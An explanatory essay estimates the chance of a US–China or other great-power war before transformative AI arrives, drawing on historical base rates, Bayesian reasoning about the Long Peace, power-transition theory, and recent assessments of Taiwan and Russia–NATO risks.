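# The chance of great-power war before transformative AI, and how it depends on timeline length

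## What the question asks

Researchers who study catastrophic risks ask how likely it is that major powers will fight each other before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The major powers are the United States, China, and usually Russia. A longer wait for transformative AI seems to make it more likely that a war comes first, because each extra year is another in which it could start.

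A longer wait for transformative AI leaves more years in which a great-power war could start, but three things complicate this. First, the risk of war varies from year to year. It rises in a crisis and falls when relations improve, so two tense years may be more dangerous than ten calm ones. Second, the approach of transformative AI may itself raise the risk, even if the wait is short, because a government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead has a reason to fight before that happens. Third, a war would change when transformative AI arrives, perhaps delaying it by destroying chip factories or hastening it by increasing military funding for research. The length of the wait therefore can't be settled before estimating the risk of war.

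### Which states, and how much fighting

A great power is a state with the military and economic weight to shape world politics. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, gives a standard scholarly definition, in which a great power has high military capability relative to other states, can use it beyond its own borders, plays a large part in international politics, and is regarded as a great power by other states. Lists of great powers differ because reputation is hard to measure. The historian Brendan Simms tests for resources, reach, reputation and resilience. According to a Hudson Institute review of his book, four countries pass, while Japan, France, Germany, India and the European Union are "almost Great Powers".

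To try to remove the guesswork from identifying great powers, Lind (2024) took an agreed list of those between 1820 and 1990 and worked out how much economic and military capability a state had needed to join them. The threshold was lower than people tend to assume. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP, and the Soviet Union sustained the Cold War with a GDP that peaked at about 44 percent of America's. Even so, only the United States and China meet the threshold today. Russia and India come close on economic size but fall far short on military spending, while Japan and Germany have the wealth but seem unlikely to build the necessary forces.

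Russia's nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, is still a good reason to include the country in a discussion of catastrophic war. Stephen Clare makes this point in *Great power conflict*, a long assessment for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with high social impact. Clare also treats India as a possible combatant.

The choice of great powers matters because each country added to the list could fight any of the others. Two powers make one pair, three make three, and four make six. In June 2023, the aggregated forecasts that Clare cites put the chance of war before 2035 at 19% for China and India and 17% for the United States and China. Leaving India off the list therefore excludes a war that forecasters considered about as likely as one between the United States and China.

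A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers. This excludes proxy wars, in which each side arms somebody else. There is no settled threshold for how much fighting counts as a war. Levy requires a great power on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Military Strategy Magazine's *How Sanguine Can We Be About Great Power War* argues that any such threshold is arbitrary, since a conflict with 999 deaths would not count. Its more serious objection is that much of the research on the decline of war takes the two world wars as its model, and so explains why a world war is unlikely but doesn't explain smaller great-power wars. The Strategist's *Is major war obsolete?* cites Levy's research for 1495 to 1975, which found only nine wars that drew in almost all the great powers, compared with 113 that involved at least one.

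Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses still other definitions in two similar-sounding questions. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett 2020) counts any war between two of the ten largest military spenders, as shown by a formal declaration, occupied territory with at least 250 casualties, or press reports describing the two as at war. *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* requires more than 10 million deaths, and the countries involved must hold over 30% of world GDP or over half the world's population. The table applies these tests, along with Levy's, to three invented cases.

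| Invented case | Levy: 1,000 battle deaths a year | Barnett: two top-ten spenders "at war" | Metaculus: world war |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese ships exchange fire for two days; 100 sailors die | No | Only if the press calls it war | No |
| The US and China fight over Taiwan for two months; 20,000 soldiers die | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fighting spreads to Europe and the rest of Asia; 30 million people die | Yes | Yes | Yes |

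If China attacks Taiwan and the United States stays out, the war could be terrible, but it would not count as a great-power war under any of the usual lists of great powers.

These differences have already led two questions about great-power war to very different answers. Barnett's question closed with the answer that the war had happened, on 21 April 2024, presumably because Ukraine's wartime budget had by then pushed it into the top ten spenders, so its war with Russia counted. A replacement question, which defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, had a median answer of April 2045. The same problem arises with past wars. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, point out that the Korean War put the United States and China on opposite sides, so whether the great powers have fought since 1945 depends on whether China already counted as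 one in 1950.

### What arrives, and how long the wait is

The term "transformative AI" comes with a rough definition and a detailed one, both from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In detail, any of three things would qualify:

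- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself

The last of these matters here because it means a military breakthrough could be the transformative event, even if no AI matches people in every area.

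Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting those standards would probably count as transformative, but that a transformative system could fall well short of them. If that is right, transformative AI will arrive no later than AGI and possibly much sooner, so a forecast of "war before AGI" may cover a longer period than one of "war before transformative AI". The choice of definition can change the expected date by years. In one set of Metaculus estimates, the first "weakly general" AI system was expected in November 2027 and the first general one in August 2033.

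Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), find the comparison with the industrial revolution too vague to settle cases, because it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. This vagueness matters when asking which event comes first. Karnofsky's first two detailed tests depend on what AI systems can do, so a laboratory could in principle meet them on a particular day, whereas the rough definition depends on changes in the world that might take years to become visible. A war that broke out in between would come before transformative AI on the rough definition and after it on the detailed one. Governments could also feel the most pressure in those years, since the capability would exist and its effects on the balance of power would still be uncertain.

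The timeline is the time from now until transformative AI arrives. Nobody knows how long that will be, so forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over possible dates. A median alone doesn't show how spread out those dates are. Two people can agree on a median of 2033 while one of them sees a real chance that transformative AI won't arrive until 2055, which would leave far more time for a war.

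Annual risk is the chance that a war begins in a given year if none has begun before. Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one war begins during a given period. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk were a constant 1%. The cumulative risk would then be about 5% over five years and about 26% over thirty. People who agree on the annual risk may therefore disagree about whether great-power war is "unlikely" or "quite likely" before transformative AI, only because they expect transformative AI at different times.

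### Why the order matters

A great-power war before transformative AI would change the conditions under which the technology is built. It could leave one of the leading countries unable to compete, put the research under military command, or end any cooperation on safety. Clare uses the Second World War to show how far a war's effects can reach. Before it, most of the world was autocratic and fascists ruled several of the strongest states. Afterwards, the victors built international institutions around human rights and cooperation. Clare worries that the winners of a war this century might have an unusually lasting influence, because transformative AI could help whoever holds power entrench their values. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an authoritarian victor with modern surveillance tools.

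Clare treats great-power conflict as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other dangers worse, so the argument holds even if no war breaks out. Clare imagines a "tension metre" for relations between the great powers, which reads highest in a world war and low in periods such as the years after the Soviet Union fell. Tension was high for most of the Cold War. Although the two superpowers never fought, the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. False alarms also became more dangerous, because leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe one is happening.

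Tension also makes it harder for countries to work together on unrelated problems. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest over American conduct towards Taiwan. Clare expects governments under this kind of pressure to neglect AI safety in order to move faster, and to find it harder to agree on shared limits. If this is right, a peaceful decade before transformative AI is only partly good news, because tension could stay high throughout, and the technology would then arrive amid the same mistrust that a war would have left behind.

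Clare puts the chance that a war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%, a range so wide that it mostly reflects ignorance. The estimate covers only the damage that a war does directly. It leaves out the risk that conflict makes a disaster with AI more likely, which matters most for the order of events. Clare also concedes that the Second World War's long-run effects were not all bad, and that the link between general tension and any particular danger may be weak. Clare's best guess is that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a specific risk such as a biological catastrophe. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still conclude that most people would do better to work on AI safety directly.

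### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The chance of a great-power war before transformative AI is different from the chance of a war by a fixed date and the chance of a war caused by the race to build transformative AI. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating these three probabilities as one.

Most published forecasts give the chance of war before a fixed date. In September 2026, Metaculus users gave a 22% chance of a world war before 2050. That forecast covers the years through 2049, so if transformative AI arrived in 2035, about fifteen of those years would fall outside the question of war before transformative AI.

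The deadline for a war before transformative AI depends on when the technology arrives, and forecasts with such a deadline are rare. A similar forecast comes from a Metaculus series on the world five years after AGI, to which Aldred (2024) contributed. In November 2025, forecasters in the series gave an 8% chance that a third world war would have happened by that stage. It is an imperfect match because it includes the five years after AGI and counts only world wars. The gap between the 8% and the 22% is consistent with an expectation that AGI will come well before 2045, but it is weak evidence that most of the danger lies after AGI. Only about 60 people made the lower forecast, against more than 3,000 for the higher one, and the two figures date from different years.

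Estimating the chance of a war caused by the AI race requires judging states' motives. *AI Warning Signs*, a forecasting question with a deadline of 2030, covers any state that commits aggression against another, or threatens to, explicitly because of the target's advances in AI. A prediction market with few participants put the chance of this at 59%. A threat is enough to count, and neither state has to be a great power, so the figure is not a forecast of great-power war. Motives are also rarely this clear. A blockade of Taiwan could be about both territory and advanced chips, and the government behind it might mention only the territory.

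Hypothetical cases show how the three questions can have different answers. Suppose China and the United States fight over Taiwan's independence in 2029 and transformative AI arrives in 2034. That war comes before both 2050 and transformative AI, but the AI race did not cause it. Now suppose transformative AI arrives in 2034 and a frightened rival bombs the leading country's data centres in 2036. The AI race caused that war, which comes before 2050 but after transformative AI. Finally, suppose war breaks out in 2055 and transformative AI arrives in 2060. That war comes before transformative AI, but forecasts that stop at 2050 do not cover it.

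A forecast can cover both events without showing which comes first. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) asks whether the world will reach 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict, and in late 2025 its forecasters gave that a 5% chance. The other 95% includes futures in which war comes first, AGI comes first, or only one of them happens.

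## How often great powers have fought

The simplest way to estimate the annual risk of great-power war is to divide the number of past wars by the number of years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller did this in *Only the Dead* (2019), which answers the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that war is in decline. According to the Mershon Center's summary of the project, *An End to War?*, Braumoeller found an average of two "systemic" wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance in any one year. Systemic wars draw in most of the great powers, as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars did.

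If the chance of a great-power war is 2% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 without one is 0.98^77, or about 21%. So even if the risk had never changed, a gap as long as the one since the Second World War, which historians call the Long Peace, would be lucky but not extraordinary. Researchers disagree about whether the Long Peace came from luck or from a lasting change in how states behave.

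### The case for a constant risk

Systemic wars are too rare to reveal a trend, so Braumoeller also studied the much more common clashes in which one state used force and the other responded with force. His data came from the Correlates of War project, whose records of conflict between states go back to 1816. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that he originally counted every use of force. He dropped the one-sided ones after Pinker objected that some, such as an American warship firing missiles at a country that could not respond, had no realistic chance of growing into a war.

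He then divided the number of clashes each year by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought. Without this step, the creation of dozens of new countries in the twentieth century would look like a rise in aggression. Pairs of neighbours count for more than pairs of distant states, but great powers are treated as able to reach almost anyone. A pair like Bolivia and Botswana hardly counts.

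To look for changes over time, he used a change-point test, which compares the rate of clashes before and after a chosen year. The test then shuffles the yearly figures between the two periods at random, thousands of times, to measure how big a difference chance alone can produce. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the rate probably changed around that year. The test repeats this for many years and corrects for the number of attempts, because with enough attempts some year will eventually stand out by chance.

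Braumoeller found one large drop in the rate at which states started conflicts, a fall of more than half at the end of the Cold War. He found no long-term decline before then, and some sign of an increase. Some versions of his test also showed a smaller drop around the Cuban Missile Crisis. When he tested only the total number of wars of several kinds, including colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, he found no change in 200 years.

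Other researchers reached similar conclusions by testing whether wars follow a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a steady average rate, so a long gap doesn't make the next event more or less likely. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found that the timing of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 fits this pattern. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found the same for conflicts since 1500 with more than 25,000 casualties, as did *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) for conflicts between states worldwide.

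These results are weaker evidence about great powers than they seem. If there are about 50 wars between states per century and only two are systemic, then systemic wars make up about 4% of the total and could become far rarer without noticeably changing the overall rate. The early data are also incomplete. The Correlates of War list contains only about two dozen states in 1816, nearly all of them European, so a comparison across two centuries partly compares nineteenth-century Europe with the whole modern world. Braumoeller accepted this criticism but pointed out that adding the missing states would add opportunities for war as well as wars, so the corrected rate could be higher or lower.

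### The case for a durable peace

Pinker, the historian Azar Gat and the political scientist John Mueller are among those who think major war has become less likely. Pinker attributes much of the change to people turning against violence. Braumoeller doubted that attitudes shape what states do so directly. Opposition to war probably peaked in the 1920s and 1930s, when governments signed a treaty to outlaw it, and he thought this opposition may even have made Hitler's rise easier. The case for a durable peace is more convincing when it rests on what states would now lose in a war.

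Nuclear weapons are the most plausible reason for a lasting change. Two states that can destroy each other have very little to gain from fighting, and the political scientist Greg Cashman reports that most of his colleagues think nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war when both sides have them. Such wars can still happen, as when India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999. Nuclear-armed states also still get into crises and minor clashes with each other, but the weapons seem to make leaders more careful about letting a clash grow.

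That protection depends on leaders understanding what is going on, and during the Cold War they sometimes didn't. 80,000 Hours describes how an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviets sent fighters after it, and the Americans sent nuclear-armed fighters to protect it. The pilot found his way out before the fighters met.

The value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, and a war would put much of that trade at risk. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving two countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts the risk of a deadly dispute between them by 32%. They concluded that growing trade between the United States and China had reduced their chance of conflict by 27%.

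That is a valuable reduction, but it is too small to explain the Long Peace. If trade had cut the 2% annual risk by 27%, the risk would still be about 1.5%, and the chance of 77 peaceful years would rise only from 21% to 32%. There are also reasons to think the true effect is smaller:

- Trade with China was worth only about 1.2% of American GDP in 2003.
- Disputes usually disrupt trade for a year or two, while a government might hope to keep conquered territory for generations. (A full-scale war would presumably do more damage to trade than the disputes in the data.)
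- World trade was at a record high just before the First World War.
- Countries that trade heavily also tend to be richer and more democratic, which makes it hard to tell what is keeping the peace.

Russett and Oneal found that belonging to the same international organisations also makes two countries less likely to fight, though trade has a larger effect. Democracy has a stronger record, because democracies almost never fight each other. But democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace, and it offers little reassurance about China or Russia today.

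Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts Braumoeller's finding that war did not decline during the Cold War, but thinks democracy, trade and institutions may have begun to reduce war since then. He noted that the world had gone seventeen years with almost no war between states, the longest such stretch since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

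### Combining the two views

Stephen Clare has produced the most explicit estimate that gives weight to both views. He uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a degree of belief in each view and adjusts it according to how well that view predicted what happened.

Clare first estimated how convincing each view would seem to someone who knew all the arguments but didn't know that the great powers had been at peace since 1945. Clare gave constant risk 65% and durable peace 35%, favoring constant risk mainly because states still compete without a world government to restrain them. Clare took constant risk to mean the historical 2% a year. For durable peace, Clare assumed that the risk had fallen by 80%, to 0.4% a year.

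| Step | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of war | 2% | 0.4% |
| Belief before considering the Long Peace | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years without war | 21% | 73% |
| Belief multiplied by that chance | 0.137 | 0.257 |
| Belief after considering the Long Peace | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of war in the following 77 years | 79% | 27% |

Dividing each number in the fourth row by their total, 0.394, gives the fifth row. The Long Peace was about three and a half times as likely under durable peace as under constant risk, enough to reverse the original 65–35 split. Weighting the two chances in the last row by the updated beliefs gives a 45% chance of war by 2100.

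Starting beliefs affect this estimate less than one might expect. Someone who began 80% confident in constant risk would end up at 55%, and someone who began at 40% would end up at 35%. Clare thinks this range is probably too narrow. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety considered the same question, and their combined estimate was 23.5%, below that range.

The annual risk is the more useful number for the next few years. Averaging 2% and 0.4% with Clare's updated weights gives just under 1%. Most of that comes from the constant-risk view, even though Clare considers it less likely. The result depends heavily on the 0.4% figure, which is a judgement about the effects of deterrence and international norms rather than a measurement. If trade reduces the risk by no more than about a quarter, nuclear weapons must account for most of the 80% fall.

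Clare acknowledges a weakness in the starting beliefs. Many of the arguments for a durable peace became popular because people wanted to explain the Long Peace, so someone who is persuaded by them and then updates on the Long Peace itself may be counting the same evidence twice.

The base-rate method implies a 22% chance of war before 2050, but in the later 80,000 Hours assessment, Clare puts the chance at about 30%, or roughly 1.3% a year. This forecast reflects particular dangers, such as the dispute over Taiwan, as well as history. It also uses a broader definition, which counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side.

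### Which wars belong in the count

The change of definition matters because Clare's 2% comes from systemic wars, which involved most of the great powers at once. A war between the United States and China alone would meet only the later definition, and wars between two or three great powers have been much more common than wars among nearly all of them. Siverson and Ward list ten wars between 1816 and 2000 with a major power on each side, or roughly one every two decades. The list includes the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War and two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in the late 1930s.

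The same confusion explains why Pinker and Braumoeller disagreed so sharply about how surprising the Long Peace is, despite using much the same historical data. Pinker put the chance of 65 years with no more than one great-power war at one in a thousand, while Braumoeller put the chance of seven peaceful decades at 24.3%. The likely difference is that Pinker counted all wars between great powers, while Braumoeller counted only the systemic ones. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that Pinker had been counting wars involving even a single great power, but the passage from Pinker refers to wars between great powers.

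| Wars counted | Period used | Average gap | Annual risk | How likely was the peace after 1945? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic wars (Braumoeller) | Past five centuries | 50 years | 2% | 21% for none in 77 years |
| Wars with a major power on each side (Siverson and Ward) | 1816–2000 | About 20 years | About 5% | About 10% for at most one in 77 years |
| Wars between great powers (Pinker) | 1495–1945 | About 7 years | About 13% | 0.1% for at most one in 65 years |

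The 10% and the seven-year gap are unpublished figures, calculated from the other numbers in their rows on the assumption that wars arrive at random at a constant rate. The 10% is biased toward the constant-risk view, because the period used to set the rate includes the quiet decades that are supposed to test it. Levy's calculation, which Siverson and Ward quote, supports the same conclusion as Pinker's. Based on the past five centuries, it puts the chance of 44 years without a war between the leading states at about 0.5%.

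The last two rows suggest that the risk was not constant even before 1945. By these counts, great powers fought about every seven years over the whole period from 1495, but only about every fourteen years between 1816 and 1945, so these wars seem to have become rarer well before nuclear weapons existed. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different lists of great powers. Still, it makes a strict constant-risk view hard to defend for great-power wars in general, though that view remains reasonable for systemic wars.

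### Why so few wars can't settle the question

The Long Peace had a 21% chance of happening if the risk of systemic war stayed constant after 1945, and was certain to happen if systemic war had become impossible. It therefore favours the theory that systemic war became impossible over the constant-risk view by less than five to one. No theory of peace can get more support than that from 77 years without a systemic war.

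More years of peace would only slowly provide evidence that the risk had changed. Braumoeller calculated that it would take about 150 years without a systemic war to show a change, because the chance of such a long gap at 2% a year would then be below the customary 5% threshold. Under a model that also accounts for the size of wars, described in an interview with Nautilus, it would take another 100 to 140 years. But a single systemic war would immediately raise belief in constant risk from Clare's 35% to about 73%, because such a war is five times as likely in any given year at 2% as at 0.4%.

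The estimated risk can depend on whether the Korean War counts as a war between great powers. Suppose, for illustration, that Clare's calculation covered all such wars, with an annual risk of 5% under constant risk and 1% under durable peace. If the Korean War doesn't count, because China wasn't yet a great power, the probability of constant risk falls to 7% and the average annual risk is about 1.3%. If it does count, that probability falls only to 29%, and the average annual risk is about 2.2%. The Vietnam War might also count, because Reiter describes a newer list of wars that records Chinese participation in it, which would put Chinese and American forces on opposite sides, as in Korea.

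The number of pairs that could fight has also changed. Siverson and Ward count an average of 19.9 pairs of major powers between 1871 and 1913, which also had only one war between major powers, and 11.8 between 1947 and 2000. On that basis, the earlier peace was more remarkable. They also add up the time that each pair spent at war. The total was 6.5 years out of 1,476 between 1816 and 1913. It was 8.25 years out of 628 between 1947 and 1989, all from the Korean War. On average, a pair of major powers therefore spent about three times as large a share of the Cold War fighting as of the century before the First World War. This comparison leaves out the two world wars, which would make the earlier record look far worse, but it shows how much one medium-sized war can change the statistics.

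More sophisticated tests haven't produced agreement either. Braumoeller found no point since 1815 at which wars became more or less deadly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that the researchers who had invited him to work with them in Oslo had found a slight decline in the deadliness of wars after the Korean War. One of them, the statistician Nils Hjort, thought Braumoeller was using the wrong tests, and Braumoeller said he was open to being persuaded. Clauset, Walter and colleagues still describe claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars as controversial in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025).

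We can estimate the risk of great-power war before transformative AI without deciding which of the two views is correct, by using the averages above, which fall between about 1% and 2% a year. The lower end fits systemic wars, and the upper end fits a definition that includes smaller ones. Either figure could be badly wrong for a particular decade, because each is an average over calm and tense years.

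### How much rarer a world war would be

Two of the ten great-power wars on Siverson and Ward's list became world wars. One in five is therefore a reasonable first guess at the chance that a great-power war becomes a world war, but two cases are a very small sample.

The figure is much lower across all wars between states. According to Clauset and colleagues, the median war since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, whereas the Second World War killed more than 16 million. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which wars with ten times as many deaths are about a third as common. Braumoeller's version of this law gives any particular war about a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the First World War's 10 million battle deaths. A war between great powers is surely more likely to reach that size, because great powers have larger armies and more allies to draw in than the average state.

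Clare's estimates imply something closer to the first guess. Clare put the chance of a great-power war by 2100 at 45%, and the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10%. Under Braumoeller's power law, any particular war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing some 30 million battle deaths, nearly twice as many as the Second World War. That figure relies on the power law holding for wars bigger than any on record, and other curves fit the existing data about as well while making such wars much less likely.

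It is also hard to tell early on which wars will grow. Clauset and colleagues compared deaths in each year of a war with deaths in the year before, and found that the fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The data for wars between states covered only 22 conflicts, all between 1946 and 2008, and none was a full-scale war between nuclear powers. Clare thinks it plausible that nuclear weapons have made great-power war about ten times less likely but about ten times deadlier, in which case expected deaths would be no lower than before.

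## How today's rivalries spread the risk over the coming years

The risk averages 1% to 2% a year, but most of it may fall in a few years of crisis. A crisis in the late 2020s could come before transformative AI even if the technology were only a few years away, while one in the 2040s would come first only if the technology took much longer.

Some political scientists think the danger of war peaks when a rising state catches up with the leading one, while others think it peaks when the rising state starts to slow down. For China, these two moments could come in different decades.

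### Rising powers and peaking powers

A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). In his account, the strongest state shapes the rules on trade, borders and alliances to suit itself. Other states catch up at different speeds as they industrialise, and some of them resent rules they didn't write. A resentful state can't do much while it is weak. Once it is nearly as strong as the leader, it can hope to win a war, and the leader can still hope to stop it, so war is most likely when the two are close to equal. This reversed the older view that equal strength keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning.

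Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), measuring power by national output. They found that the strongest states fought major wars with each other only when one was overtaking another, and even then only about half the time. Graham Allison brought the theory to a wider audience with *Destined for War* (2017). It lists sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

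That record is a poor basis for putting the chance of war between the United States and China at 75%. Allison chose the cases, and historians dispute some of them. The rivalries also tended to last for decades, and a 75% chance of war over forty years, for example, averages about 3.4% a year. Neither of his two cases after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, led to war. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino raised a more basic objection in 2009, arguing that changes in which state is most powerful have been rare and have more often resulted from wars than caused them.

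It is also hard to say when China and the United States will be equal, or whether they already are. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 geopolitical experts, run in November and December 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which 58% expected China to be the top economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on economics at the council, think that majority is probably wrong. At market exchange rates, American GDP was about $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and if 2025 growth rates continued, China would not overtake until 2041. After adjusting for China's lower prices, however, its economy has been larger for about a decade.

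Military comparisons have the same problem. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) describes a Washington consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, against $152 billion for the United States. Other researchers think the estimate's price adjustment exaggerates the Chinese figure. The United States was far ahead in total military spending in 2025, with $954 billion to China's $336 billion. Power-transition theory could put the greatest danger now, in the 2040s, or never, depending on the measure.

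Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a state is most dangerous when it has risen quickly and then begins to slow. A state that expects to be stronger in ten years has good reason to wait. A long boom gives a state a large army and large ambitions, but also frightens other countries into arming and allying against it. If growth then slows, its leaders may decide they will never have a better chance. Two of their main examples are Germany in 1914, whose generals feared Russia's growing army, and Japan in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil. Brands and Beckley expected China to be at its most dangerous in the 2020s.

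China does have the kind of trouble they describe. Lipsky and Yin point to a long property slump, indebted local governments and a forecast of about 70 elderly dependants for every 100 people of working age by 2060. But China's official growth rate was still 5% in 2024, so it is debatable whether the country has peaked.

A slowdown also doesn't reliably lead to a war with another great power. In one of Beckley's own cases, the United States responded to hard times in the 1890s by building up its navy and seizing colonies, but it didn't fight any of the strongest states. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) looked at eighteen occasions since 1870 when a great power lost ground to others, and found that it usually cut back its commitments. Those cases aren't a perfect test, since a state can lose ground without having boomed first. M. Taylor Fravel has found that China's leaders tended to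 compromise in border disputes when they faced unrest at home.

Much of this disagreement depends on what Xi Jinping believes. If he thinks China's position will keep improving, he doesn't have to worry about running out of time to act. World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* covers an Asia Society report from 1 December 2026 on what to expect from China in 2027. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official now at the society, thinks Xi still hopes to take control of Taiwan peacefully and believes time is on his side. That counts against the peaking-power argument for now. But Morris also thinks Xi's confidence depends heavily on Taiwan's politics, which could change much faster than China's economy.

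### Taiwan after 2027

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan but has no treaty that obliges it to fight. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, which raises the stakes for both sides.

For several years, American planning centred on 2027. Xataka's *En 2021, un almirante lanzó una predicción sobre China* reports that Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan would emerge within six years. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that Xi had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of the Chinese military. GDN Online reported that in late 2025 the Pentagon still believed China was preparing to be able to win a war over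 Taiwan by then.

A country can be ready to invade without planning to. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, told a conference in October 2026 that 2027 is a deadline for his own forces' preparations, not a forecast of war. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, had no fixed timeline for unification, and knew that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, according to *U.S. Intelligence* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

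By October, American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, gives two main reasons. The first is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the military. The second is Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government. China also seems to have concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion would have to succeed quickly, and one official thought China still lacked too much of what that would require.

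The same officials expect the risk to rise afterwards, especially if President Lai Ching-te wins again, in which case "2028 becomes pretty sporty," one of them said. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, who shares the worry, told a security conference in late November that the talk was now of 2028, as Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione* reports. Donald Trump said in 2025 that Xi had promised him China would not invade while Trump was president. That would put the danger slightly later still, after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

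This is a good example of how unevenly the risk can fall. Someone who expects transformative AI by the end of 2027 can give an invasion of Taiwan very little weight. Someone who expects it in 2031 has to allow for at least two elections that could change Beijing's plans, since the United States also chooses a president in 2028. (The officials disagreed about how much that election matters to China.)

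The year 2027 may be less safe than it looks. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against dismissing what China has already built. China has modified civilian ferries to launch armoured vehicles, developed equipment for landing troops without a port, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. On 3 November, Taiwan's national security chief published a map showing more than 100 Chinese naval and other government vessels across the region, up from 53 a week earlier. Outsiders can count ships and missiles but have to guess at a government's intentions, which can change much faster than it can build a fleet.

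David Finkelstein, a retired army officer at the Asia Society, lists six possible reasons why Beijing has not attacked:

- it still prefers peaceful unification
- it thinks time is on its side
- it believes its present methods of pressure are working
- it fears the political consequences of losing
- it doubts how well its forces would fight
- the United States might intervene

Only the last of these depends directly on American military power. If that is right, most of what restrains China could weaken without any change in the military balance, for instance if Taiwan re-elected Lai and the purged commands recovered.

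A war could also begin without an invasion. Morris describes how China sent dozens of coastguard ships to the waters east of Taiwan in the summer of 2026 to act as if it had the right to police them. This sort of pressure stops short of open fighting, but it puts armed crews from rival governments close together and gives each a legal reason not to back down.

### Russia and NATO

Russia fits neither theory neatly. Few people expect it to overtake the United States, and its fastest growth ended well before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the Atlantic Council survey, 36% of the experts named it as a country that could break up by 2036. But a weak state with a huge nuclear arsenal can still take risks, particularly if it thinks its opponents are divided.

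Officials worry most about a small attack. NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Russia could test that promise by seizing a small piece of land, perhaps in Estonia, and betting that the larger members wouldn't go to war over it. *US think tank war games Putin death, invasion of NATO state* (Cook, 2026) describes a RAND Europe scenario in which Vladimir Putin's death in early 2027 eventually leads to NATO fighting Russian troops in 2030. RAND presented this as one possible path, not a prediction. Russia denies planning to attack NATO.

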